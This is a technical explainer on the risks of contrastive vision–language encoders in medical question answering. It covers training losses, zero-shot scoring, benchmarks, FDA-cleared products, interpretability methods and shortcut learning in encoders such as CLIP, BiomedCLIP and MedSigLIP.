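# Risks of contrastive vision–language encoders in medical visual question answering and treatment recommendation

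## What is a contrastive encoder, and how does it help answer a question about a scan?

A contrastive vision–language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and developers train the two together so that an image and its matching text produce similar lists. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet and released in 2021. Hospitals have similar pairs of images and text, since radiologists write reports on the scans they read.

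Medical software uses contrastive encoders to label scans, to find earlier cases that resemble a new one, and to supply the image input for language models that answer clinical questions. In medical visual question answering (Med-VQA), a system receives a medical image and a plain-language question about it, such as "Is there fluid around the left lung?", and must answer it. *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (Eslami, de Melo and Meinel, 2021) says Med-VQA is appealing because it could help clinicians interpret images and give them something like a second opinion.

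### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers is called an embedding. In OpenAI's released CLIP models it has between 512 and 1,024 entries, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity, the encoder's measure of likeness, is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, so only the arrows' directions affect the result. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

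CLIP's image network is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small square patches and processes them together. Its text network is a transformer that accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). A final linear step in each network gives both outputs the same number of entries, so that a picture and a sentence can be compared. The token limit is tight for medical text. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) adapted CLIP to chest X-rays under the name CheXzero and trained it on the "impression", the short summary in a radiology report. Fitting 98% of full reports required a second version with room for 512 tokens.

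### The contrastive loss

The training method comes from earlier work on medical images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, trained one encoder on about 217,000 pairs of chest X-rays and reports and another on 48,000 pairs from bone imaging. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, simplified that method and ran it on 400 million pairs. They had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but training it only to match captions with pictures used computing power far more efficiently.

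Training proceeds in batches. Take *N* matching pairs, and write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image *i* and text *j*. The true pairs are those where *i* = *j*; every other combination is a mismatch. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

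The left-hand term compares one image with every text in the batch, and the right-hand term compares one text with every image. The two terms have equal weight, so the loss is symmetric. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first image is a chest X-ray with a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.07, the value from which CLIP's training starts, the row for that image looks like this:

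| Text in the batch | Similarity | Divided by 0.07 | Exponential | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion" (true partner) | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 64.6% |
| "Left lower lobe consolidation" | 0.25 | 3.57 | 35.6 | 31.6% |
| "Fracture of the distal radius" | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 3.7% |

The loss for this row is −log(0.646), or about 0.44, and would be zero if the true partner had the whole share. Training therefore raises the first similarity and lowers the other two in proportion to their shares, so it pushes down the consolidation report about eight and a half times as strongly as the wrist fracture report. This is how near misses shape the encoder, but training pushes down the consolidation report just as strongly if it is also true of this patient.

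Lowering the temperature to 0.01 gives the true partner a probability of 99.3% with the same three similarities, and the loss for the row falls almost to zero. CLIP learns its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues had to stop it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable. They also used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one matching text and 32,767 wrong ones. Tiu and colleagues got their best results on X-rays with batches of 64.

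### From two similarities to a label

Once trained, the pair of networks can classify images without labelled examples of the categories. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a user writes a text prompt for each possible label, the networks embed the prompts and the image, and the label whose prompt is most similar to the image is chosen. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled pictures. The same model was weak at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, though they doubted that zero-shot classification can be fairly tested on a task that nearly all untrained people would fail.

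A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so making the diseases compete with each other would be a mistake. Tiu and colleagues instead set each finding against its own denial. Say an X-ray has a similarity of 0.27 to "pleural effusion" and 0.25 to "no pleural effusion" (invented numbers again). At a temperature of 0.01 these become 27 and 25, and the score for effusion is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

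The 0.88 is computed from the gap of 0.02 between the two similarities and the temperature, so it is not an 88% chance that the patient has an effusion. Similarities of 0.07 and 0.05 would produce the same score, as would an unrelated image with the same gap. At a temperature of 0.07, the same X-ray scores 0.57. The wording of the prompt can also change the score. On ImageNet, putting "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and Tiu and colleagues warn that a prompt may work badly if the training reports described the condition in other words.

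The calculation does not account for how common the disease is either. Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification amounts to a logistic regression with no bias term. In a regression fitted to patients, this constant would normally account for the base rate. The omission matters because the base rate affects what share of flagged patients have the disease. If a cut-off catches 90% of effusions and wrongly flags 10% of clear X-rays, about 79% of flagged patients really have an effusion on a ward where 30% of patients have one. In a screening programme where 1% have one, about 8% of flagged patients do.

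The scores can rank X-rays. CheXzero's area under the curve for pleural effusion was 0.932, so a randomly chosen X-ray with an effusion outscored a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time. To turn rankings into yes-or-no calls, Tiu and colleagues needed a cut-off for each disease, which they chose using X-rays that radiologists had labelled. With these cut-offs, CheXzero performed about as well as three radiologists. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.523 over five conditions, compared with 0.530 for the radiologists. So "zero-shot" describes the training but not the choice of cut-offs, and a hospital with different patients or scanners would have reason to check the cut-offs again.

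### Three ways to use the encoder

The most direct use of the encoder is to compare an image with text prompts or stored cases. A hospital can embed its archive once, embed each new scan as it arrives, and retrieve the old cases with the highest cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested searches using either an image or a written description as the query. If the encoder places two clinically different scans close together, the search returns the wrong case, and no later step corrects the error.

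Developers can also keep the encoder fixed and train a small classifier on its embeddings with labelled scans, often with just one weight per entry plus a bias. The encoder is then a backbone, a pretrained network whose output another model uses. This is usually more accurate than using prompts with the same embeddings. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot classification trailed a fully trained linear classifier by 10 to 25 percentage points on most of their datasets. An embedding can therefore contain a distinction that the prompts do not reveal. Earlier Med-VQA systems, including those that Eslami and colleagues tested, took a similar approach, merging image features with an encoding of the question and picking an answer from a fixed list.

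A fixed list cannot cover everything a clinician may want to ask. Newer systems therefore pass image features through a connecting layer into a language model, which writes the answer. *Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) divides such a multimodal language model into a vision module, a projector module and a text-generation module. Developers leave out CLIP's text network because it has no role in this arrangement.

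### One question about one scan

MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, is a convenient example because the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes its design. Its image encoder, MedSigLIP, is a medical version of SigLIP. SigLIP is closely related to CLIP, but its loss scores each image–text pair separately instead of relative to the other texts in the batch. Suppose a doctor gives MedGemma a chest X-ray 3,000 pixels tall and asks, "Is there a pleural effusion on the left?"

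The software first shrinks the image to fit a square of 896 by 896 pixels, so each pixel represents about eleven of the originals. CheXzero's square was 224 pixels wide, so each pixel would represent roughly 180. A large effusion is still easy to see after this, but a hairline fracture may be lost, and Tiu and colleagues themselves wanted larger images for small findings. Computed tomography (CT) loses more information at this stage because MedGemma takes flat slices instead of the full volume and compresses the scanner's range of densities into three preset windows.

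The encoder then turns the patches into a grid of features. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that MedGemma uses 256 image tokens, one for every 56-by-56 block of the shrunken picture. Each token is a long list of numbers, so having few tokens doesn't necessarily mean losing fine detail. Whether the tokens keep that detail depends on which differences the training rewarded. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that learning from reports favours the gist and may suppress local distinctions that the report does not need. The contrastive loss compares a single embedding for the whole image, whereas the language model receives the grid of features from which the encoder builds that embedding. An error in the whole-image embedding is therefore a reason to suspect the grid, but it doesn't prove that the grid has the same fault.

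The connecting layer then turns the image features into tokens for the language model. In LLaVA, the general-purpose system that many medical models copied, this layer is a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes it as **H** = **W** · **Z**, where **Z** holds the image features, **W** is a table of trained weights, and **H** holds the resulting tokens, each as long as the language model's own word embeddings. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) proposes a way to measure the damage this layer does. It lists each image's *k* nearest neighbours before and after the layer, and calculates the share that appears in both lists. If two of an image's three neighbours appear in both, the overlap is two thirds. Low overlap suggests damage but doesn't prove it, because the matrix may have rearranged distances in a way that a later layer could in principle undo.

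Finally, the language model receives the image tokens and the question tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of each new token depends on the image tokens, the question and the words already written (*Focus on What Matters*, 2025). The model answers "yes" if that is the most likely continuation.

A scan can permanently lose information when it is shrunk, in the encoder, or in the connecting layer. If any of these stages produces the same numbers for an X-ray with an effusion and one without, every later stage must treat the two identically, however capable the language model is. Training the language model on more questions does not restore the lost information, and in some designs the language model is the only large part that such training changes. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023), for example, kept the image encoder frozen throughout.

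A language model can also make poor use of its image tokens, which is a more hopeful fault because the information is still there. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) offers evidence that this happens. On four collections of skin images, MedSigLIP alone, comparing each picture with the names of the candidate conditions, beat the full MedGemma by an average of 10.26 percentage points, even though MedGemma contains MedSigLIP's image encoder. On one of the four, Fitzpatrick17k, MedSigLIP scored 28.37% and MedGemma 16.73%, both of which are poor. The gap suggests that useful information is lost or ignored after the encoder, but the comparison doesn't show whether the connecting layer or the language model is responsible. MedSigLIP also had the help of its text network, which MedGemma lacks.

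Outsiders can follow this path only where developers publish it, and many current proprietary models come with no description of their image encoder. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the encoder design or training data of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Such a model may have a weakness found in CLIP-type encoders, or its developers may have used another design or trained the weakness away. Only tests on the model itself can show whether the weakness is present.

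### The standard question sets

Researchers have mostly tested Med-VQA systems on three public datasets. VQA-RAD has 315 radiology images and 3,515 question–answer pairs from clinicians, and most of the questions are about whether an abnormality is present. SLAKE has questions in English and Chinese. Its English part has 642 images and more than 7,000 question–answer pairs, most often about which organ the image shows. PathVQA has questions about pathology images, such as stained tissue under a microscope.

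All three datasets are small or flawed enough that scores on them need careful interpretation. Google's developers dropped PathVQA from MedGemma's training data over possible quality problems. In the version of VQA-RAD that Eslami and colleagues used, following earlier work, every test image also appears in the training set with different questions, so a system can do well partly because it was trained on the same images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* splits VQA-RAD differently for this reason, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original split.

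## Why do medical systems use encoders that are hard to inspect?

Developers adopted contrastive encoders mainly because expert labels are scarce. Obaido, Mienye and colleagues (2026) write in *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* that labelling a medical image often takes a specialist, and that specialists are expensive and don't always agree on the label. Hospitals and journals already hold millions of images with written descriptions, such as the reports radiologists write for referring doctors. Contrastive training can reuse these descriptions without any further labelling.

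Most applications still need some labels later, if only to choose cut-offs, but they may need far fewer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BiomedCLIP* on a standard pneumonia dataset, using a contrastive encoder they had trained on figures from scientific articles. A linear classifier on BiomedCLIP's embeddings, trained with 10% of the labelled X-rays, beat the specialised radiology encoder BioViL even when BioViL used all of them.

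One encoder can also serve several specialties. The *MedGemma Technical Report* compares MedSigLIP with Google's earlier single-specialty encoders. On 13 chest X-ray findings, MedSigLIP's zero-shot area under the curve (AUC) averaged 0.844, compared with 0.824 for the chest X-ray encoder, which uses much larger images. On 79 skin conditions, a linear classifier scored 0.881 with MedSigLIP's embeddings and 0.843 with the skin encoder's. On pathology images, the pathology encoder scored slightly higher than MedSigLIP, at 0.897 to 0.878.

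This is a good trade-off for a company that would otherwise have to build and maintain an encoder for each specialty. However, performance varies widely around the averages. MedSigLIP's zero-shot AUC was 0.931 for lung opacity but 0.708 for fractures, and anyone who builds on the encoder starts with the same weaknesses. A fault in a shared encoder can affect the interpretation of X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images at once.

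Privacy is another reason, because a hospital can run an open encoder on its own computers without any scan leaving the building. Google recommends MedGemma to developers who need a model that works offline or stays unchanged for documentation purposes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to find public substitutes for private scans. For each of 980 hospital images, they retrieved the most similar figures from published articles, which a hospital could show to an outside model such as GPT-4. The substitutes recovered 95% of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) cases, but for enlarged hearts they did worse than substitutes chosen by ordinary CLIP.

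### From PubMedCLIP to the encoders of 2026

PubMedCLIP was the first contrastive encoder built for Med-VQA. Eslami and colleagues made it in 2021 by training CLIP further on about 80,000 medical images from PubMed articles, with captions that averaged 20 words. They then replaced one part of the image encoder with it in two existing Med-VQA systems, MEVF and QCR, and left the rest unchanged.

The paper's abstract reports gains in overall accuracy of up to 3%, but its full results include a larger one. On VQA-RAD, QCR rose from 69.2% to 72.1% and MEVF from 60.8% to 66.5%, averaged over ten runs. With ordinary CLIP, which had no extra medical training, the two systems reached 71.3% and 65.4%, so most of the improvement came from CLIP, and training on medical captions added about one percentage point.

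CheXzero followed in 2022, using chest X-ray reports instead of journal captions. BiomedCLIP covered a broader range of images. Microsoft researchers trained it on 15.3 million figure–caption pairs from 4.4 million articles, including scans, microscope slides and many charts and tables. They replaced CLIP's text network with PubMedBERT, a language model already trained on biomedical articles, and allowed longer captions and larger images.

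Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested retrieval by having BiomedCLIP match images with captions from 725,739 held-out pairs. It ranked the correct match first in 56% of cases and among the top five in 77%. PubMedCLIP did worse than the original CLIP. The researchers attribute this to its small, radiology-only training set, and suspect that the further training erased some of what CLIP had learned. In Med-VQA, BiomedCLIP outperformed PubMedCLIP by about one percentage point on VQA-RAD and six on SLAKE.

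LLaVA-Med (2023) and MedGemma (2025) replaced the fixed list of answers with a language model. Google made MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, by training SigLIP further on more than 33 million medical image–text pairs. About 32.6 million of these used patches of pathology slides. The remaining 635,000 or so, about 2%, included 231,483 chest X-ray pairs. To preserve the encoder's general abilities, Google also kept SigLIP's original web pictures in the training and gave the medical data a weight of only 2%, so most of the training examples were ordinary pictures from the web.

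MedGemma's 2026 successor uses the same encoder. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google froze MedSigLIP and trained only the language side to handle full CT and MRI volumes. The software still works with flat slices, at most 85 (21,760 image tokens) per question. The encoder processes each slice separately, so the language model must make any comparison between them. Accuracy on an internal set of CT volumes rose from 58.2% to 61.1%. Google says the model needs clinical fine-tuning before deployment.

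Other groups are training encoders directly on three-dimensional scans, or on a single type of scan. *Jolia* (2026) presents a contrastive encoder for three-dimensional CT that aligns images and text concept by concept. *TextSLIP* (2026) describes an encoder trained on 7 million pairs of brain MRI images and text, with a second contrastive loss that compares sentences with each other. *Nature* published Merlin, a vision–language model for CT, in 2026 (listed in the references of *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, 2026).

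### Is a medical encoder better than a general one?

PubMedCLIP's one-point gain over CLIP raises the question of how much medical training helps. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, MedVLMBench, to test this. It compares generalist models, trained mostly on everyday material, with specialist medical models from the same family, such as SigLIP with MedSigLIP. The first version covered 18 models. Its 144 diagnostic and 72 question-answering tasks were combinations of models, settings and only ten datasets.

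The first version reported that specialist models clearly outperformed general ones without adaptation to the task. The most striking example was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, on which the specialist model MedCLIP had an AUC of 0.906 and CLIP had 0.410, which is no better than guessing. However, MedCLIP was trained partly on data from CheXpert, so the comparison favored it.

A later version, with 12 datasets, reaches more cautious conclusions. Averaged over the contrastive models, the specialists' lead in diagnosis was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11, so there may be no general advantage. In question answering the lead was 0.07, and its interval (0.01 to 0.12) excludes zero.

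The order reversed when Zhong and colleagues lightly adapted the generalists by training small add-ons, such as a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, on labelled images from each task. The adapted generalists beat unadapted specialists by 0.18 in diagnosis and 0.09 in question answering. This comparison favoured the generalists, since only they had labelled examples to learn from. When both had labelled examples and the type of image was unfamiliar to the specialist, the generalists' lead shrank to 0.05 in diagnosis (interval −0.01 to 0.11) and 0.06 in question answering.

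Some of the comparisons also use very little data. PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, has 364 training images and 56 test images. The adapted generalists averaged an AUC of 0.779 on it, compared with 0.759 for the best unadapted specialist, but 56 test images are too few to tell whether a difference that small is real.

The benchmark gives hospitals a reason not to treat the word "medical" as evidence that a model will work on their scans. If a hospital has labelled scans and people who can run a validation, a general encoder may do as well as a medical one. A hospital with neither lacks the main way to improve a general encoder and the means to check a medical one. Zhong and colleagues did not measure calibration or compare groups of patients, so a model could rank first on MedVLMBench and still be unsafe in both respects.

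### What has reached products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,500 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2026, about 69% of them in radiology, according to *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). The survey is by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions. It lists 14 cleared devices that use a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, or a related design. That count is generous, because Innolitics inferred eight of the entries from press releases, research papers and similar sources, and it says one of those eight, Paige Prostate, runs on an older design.

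The company Aidoc has the clearest record of using a foundation model in cleared medical tools. It attributes its December 2024 clearance for a rib fracture tool to a foundation model called CARE, and trade press has linked a May 2025 clearance to the same model. Two more clearances in early 2026 each cover several conditions. All four clearances are for triage tools, which flag urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner.

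Two products that write draft reports are at an earlier regulatory stage. Both hold a breakthrough device designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale.

| Product | FDA status | Published description of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc rib fracture triage | Cleared December 2024 | "Deep learning algorithm" in the FDA summary; CARE in Aidoc's press release |
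| Aidoc aortic dissection triage | Cleared May 2025 | "Deep learning algorithm" in the FDA summary; CARE in trade press |
| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | Cleared 7 January 2026 | "Foundation model-based" system |
| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT for four chest and shoulder conditions | Cleared 26 February 2026 | "Foundation model-based" system |
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Breakthrough designation, reported March 2026 | Generative vision–language model |
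| Aidoc First Read | Breakthrough designation, reported June 2026 | Same architecture as Aidoc's abdominal CT triage tool |

Cognita Chest X-Ray writes a preliminary report that a radiologist then corrects and signs. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports preliminary internal figures from the parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which claims that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently and that detection improved by between 16% and 65%, depending on the finding. The detection percentages mean little without the starting rates, because a 65% improvement could be a rise from 20% of cases to 33%, or from 60% to 99%.

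First Read also drafts text from chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), its FDA breakthrough device designation covers four life-threatening findings, and the product is for investigational use only. Aidoc says that nearly 2,000 hospitals use its platform, which has analysed more than 120 million patient cases. Those figures cover the whole platform, so they are not evidence about First Read.

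None of the descriptions in the table is enough to tell whether the product has a contrastive encoder. "Foundation model" refers to broad training, which developers can do with many different losses. "Vision–language model" is a stronger hint, because many published models of this kind start from CLIP or SigLIP.

Other companies' filings are just as vague. The FDA summary for a new version of Annalise Enterprise, cleared on 3 March 2026, does not mention a foundation model, although the parent company had publicly launched one for radiology. Innolitics, a firm that prepares such filings, thinks manufacturers choose familiar wording to make approval easier and to hide details from competitors. The firm's experience makes this plausible, but it is still a guess about motives.

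### Unknown provenance

A buyer who cannot find out which encoder a product contains has a provenance problem. The buyer doesn't know what data the developers trained on, which version of the encoder they used, or what has changed since the last release. Someone at the company usually knows these facts and could write them down.

Open models can also be hard to inspect when their training data is not public. Anyone can download MedSigLIP, but the pathology patches that make up about 98% of its medical image–text pairs come from an internal collection. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether the patches came from only a few laboratories or include images from a planned test.

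It can be unclear even which encoder a system uses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues state that LLaVA-Med uses BiomedCLIP, while Zhong and colleagues list ordinary CLIP for the version they tested. They may both be right, since the *MedGemma Technical Report* labels one set of results "LLaVA-Med (BioMedCLIP)", possibly to distinguish it from a version with another encoder. Someone who finds a fault in BiomedCLIP would need to know which version of LLaVA-Med a hospital has before warning anyone.

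Updates make inspection harder. Qure.ai replaced the convolutional encoder in its chest X-ray tool, qXR-Detect, with a vision transformer. The company disclosed the change in its FDA summary, so hospitals could at least know that their earlier tests applied to a different network.

A product's performance can also change substantially while its encoder stays the same. Between MedGemma 1 and 1.5, the score on SLAKE fell from 72.3 to 59.8, while accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%. Part of the drop may come from different phrasing, because Google revised its prompts and the SLAKE score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. But a hospital that had chosen the first version for question answering would still have reason to test the new one.

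### Unreadable computation

Even with full disclosure, nobody could read the encoder's computation. MedSigLIP's image encoder has about 400 million parameters, and the embedding it produces has no entry labeled "fluid" or "fracture".

The contrastive loss gives the individual entries of an embedding no fixed meaning, because it depends only on similarities, which stay the same if every image and text embedding is rotated in the same way. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is still (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Two encoders could therefore give the same similarity for every image and text while having completely different numbers in their embeddings. A radiologist would learn nothing from looking at a single entry alone.

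Researchers have to study the embedding indirectly, and the simplest tool is a linear probe. This is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings to test whether they contain information about some property. If the probe does well on new images, the embeddings contain that information in an easily usable form. In Google's tests on five grades of diabetic eye disease, MedSigLIP's AUC was 0.759 with text prompts and 0.857 with a linear probe.

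A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate what an encoder represents. A probe for collapsed lungs might succeed by detecting the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them, and its accuracy would not reveal this. A poor result may only mean that the probe had too few labels. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* reports that on PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin lesion images, a probe trained on eight examples per class reached 53.33%, while MedSigLIP reached 55.42% using only the names of the conditions.

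The full system also may not use information that a probe can find in the encoder. On Fitzpatrick17k, a probe trained on eight examples per class scored 38.43%, while MedGemma itself scored only 20.72% with eight labelled examples per class in its prompt.

Sparse autoencoders look for properties that nobody has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding **z** from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

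$$\mathbf{z} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ₖ is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the weights *a*ₖ are zero for any one image. Researchers then look at the images with the highest weight for a direction and try to name what those images have in common.

For a contrastive encoder, cosine similarity therefore splits into a contribution from each direction, plus contributions from the constant and the dictionary's reconstruction error. An auditor could find that one direction accounted for most of the match between an X-ray and the prompt "pleural effusion".

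An auditor who names a direction in the embedding after what its top images share may get the name wrong. If those images all show effusions, they may also all come from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Removing the direction would show how much it affects the score, but the auditor would need X-rays with effusions from ordinary scanners and portable X-rays without effusions to find out what it responds to.

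### Why a plausible heatmap is not enough

Clinicians are more likely to see a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered to the answer. One common method, Grad-CAM, weights each of the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the answer's score responds to it, then adds them up. Eslami and colleagues proposed using it to find out which image regions influenced PubMedCLIP's wrong answers. Other heatmaps show attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens.

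Token attribution extends the idea to everything the language model receives. It estimates how much each image token and each word of the question contributed to an answer, either by adding up attention or, more reliably, by changing a token and measuring the effect on the output. The same dermatology work on MedGemma used a simple version of this. When the researchers asked the model to describe a lesion before naming it, attention to the image tokens rose by 30–40%, and the sample heatmaps became more concentrated on the lesion. Accuracy also improved, which is consistent with the model making better use of the image, though attention alone could not have established this.

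A heatmap gives a location, but a clinician also needs to know how the model classified what is there. Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows an effusion. It answers "yes", and the heatmap highlights the base of the left lung, where fluid collects. The model could have responded to a drainage tube in the same place, or mistaken a consolidation for fluid, and the heatmap would look much the same. It would also look the same if the model had responded to the fluid but answered "no".

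The location is not very precise either. MedGemma's 256 image tokens form a 16-by-16 grid, so on an X-ray 3,000 pixels tall, each square covers about 188 pixels in each direction. Smoothing such a coarse map for display can make it look far more precise than it is.

A better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. If covering the highlighted area changes the answer, and covering an equally large area elsewhere does not, the highlighted area probably mattered. But the covered patch may itself change the answer of a model that has never seen one, so replacing the area with realistic tissue, such as clear lung, is fairer.

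Changing the text can also show what a model relies on. MedGemma reached 52.23% accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 when it was given a written description of each candidate disease. Accuracy fell to 15.64% when the descriptions were shuffled so that each disease had the wrong one. This is good evidence that the model relied on the descriptions, and it doesn't depend on interpreting a coloured map.

Written explanations deserve the same suspicion as heatmaps. MedGemma mistook a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, citing a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not in the image. The phrase is a textbook description of the cancer, so it would reassure a reader who had not looked closely at the image.

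The researchers then covered the main lesion in 200 images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, and could produce the same kind of explanation for a hidden lesion. When asked to describe the image first, it declined to answer in 72% of cases, up from 12%, but still gave a diagnosis for the other 56 images.

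## What does contrastive training on medical images teach, and what does it leave out?

Contrastive training teaches an encoder whatever helps it match an image with its own text and reject the other texts in the batch, so it learns clinical detail only as far as that helps with matching. If the other texts describe obviously different images, a rough impression is enough. If they describe patients with the same findings, clinical detail cannot identify the right text, and the encoder can lower the loss further only by using other cues, such as a radiologist's favourite phrase or a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

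### Batches that are too easy

Suppose the X-ray with a small left pleural effusion is in a batch with two wrong texts, one about a broken wrist and one about a mole. An encoder that merely recognises a chest X-ray could give both of them a similarity of 0. If the true text scores 0.30 and the temperature is 0.07, the loss for that row is

$$\log\left(1+2e^{-0.30/0.07}\right)\approx 0.03$$

The loss was 0.44 when one of the wrong texts described a consolidation. When the loss can fall by only another 0.03, the encoder gets almost no training signal for learning which side the fluid is on or how fluid differs from consolidation.

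A larger batch is more likely to contain wrong texts that nearly match the image, but the mix of data matters too. If MedSigLIP's batches had the same mix as its full training data, about 98 of every 100 wrong texts for a chest X-ray described ordinary web pictures.

*SPADE* (2025) raises the same concern about an encoder that matches pathology images with measurements of gene activity. The training data came from several organs, so the encoder could succeed just by telling tissue types apart. To prevent this, the developers grouped similar images and drew each image's incorrect matches from its own group.

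The contrastive loss does not rule out such shortcuts. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, for any single feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it ignores the feature completely or distinguishes all its values. The proof assumes idealised conditions, including independent features and an unlimited supply of wrong matches.

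They also trained 33 image-only encoders on artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. With harder wrong matches, the encoders instead learned shape and texture at the expense of colour. Mathematically, this is because an encoder minimises its loss by ignoring any feature that everything in a batch shares. By the same reasoning, representing effusions would not lower an encoder's loss on a batch in which every image shows one.

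Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, added a shortcut to image–text training by overlaying a number on each photograph and adding the same number to its captions, so the number alone identified the match. After this training, CLIP and a smaller model, VSE++, matched images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. When tested without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before the extra training. Putting numbers on only the images or only the captions did not harm CLIP's performance, so its decline was not caused by the numbers making the pictures or captions harder to read. Two published remedies recovered only part of the lost performance.

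Giving every pair a unique number is an extreme case, and the damage was smaller when more pairs shared a number. Hospital archives contain weaker cues of the same kind. For instance, a chest tube is easy to see on an X-ray, and the report may well mention it.

The obvious remedy is to fill each batch with similar cases, but one patient's report is often true of similar patients, so training can push true matches apart. *ViKL* (2024), a system for reading mammograms, is designed to avoid this. It chooses wrong matches by counting how many recorded lesion features differ from those of the current case, and it keeps only one case when several in a batch have identical features.

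### Reports that are true of other patients

A sentence such as "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall) is true of most chest X-rays, but ordinary contrastive training treats it as correct for one image in the batch and wrong for all the others. A compatible text is a report that is true of an image but was written for another patient. Researchers usually call an image paired with a compatible text a "false negative", which here does not mean a missed diagnosis.

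Compatible texts are common in radiology. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Yunhe Gao and colleagues at Stanford counted them in 1,000 batches sampled from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. In a batch of 128, "No lung opacity" was also true of about 85 of the 127 other images, "Lung opacity" of about 14, and "fracture" of about two. Obaido and colleagues point out that repeat examinations from related groups of patients can cause the same problem.

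Gao and colleagues worked out how compatible texts affect training. For one image in a batch of *B* texts, let *m* be the number of texts that are true of it, including its own. Then define three lists, each with one entry per text:

- **p** is the share that the encoder currently gives each text, as in the last column of the earlier worked example.
- **e** is the target of ordinary contrastive training, with 1 for the image's own text and 0 for every other text.
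- **q** is a target based on clinical content, with 1/*m* for each true text and 0 for the rest.

Each training step pushes the similarities, after division by the temperature, in the direction **e** − **p**. Adding and subtracting **q** splits that push into two parts:

$$\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}=\underbrace{(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p})}_{\text{semantic part}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{q})}_{\text{identity part}}$$

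The semantic part raises the scores of texts that are true of the image and lowers the scores of the others, and it shrinks to zero as the encoder learns to do this. The identity part raises the score of the image's own text and lowers the scores of the other true texts. It does not depend on **p**, so it stays the same size however much the encoder has learned.

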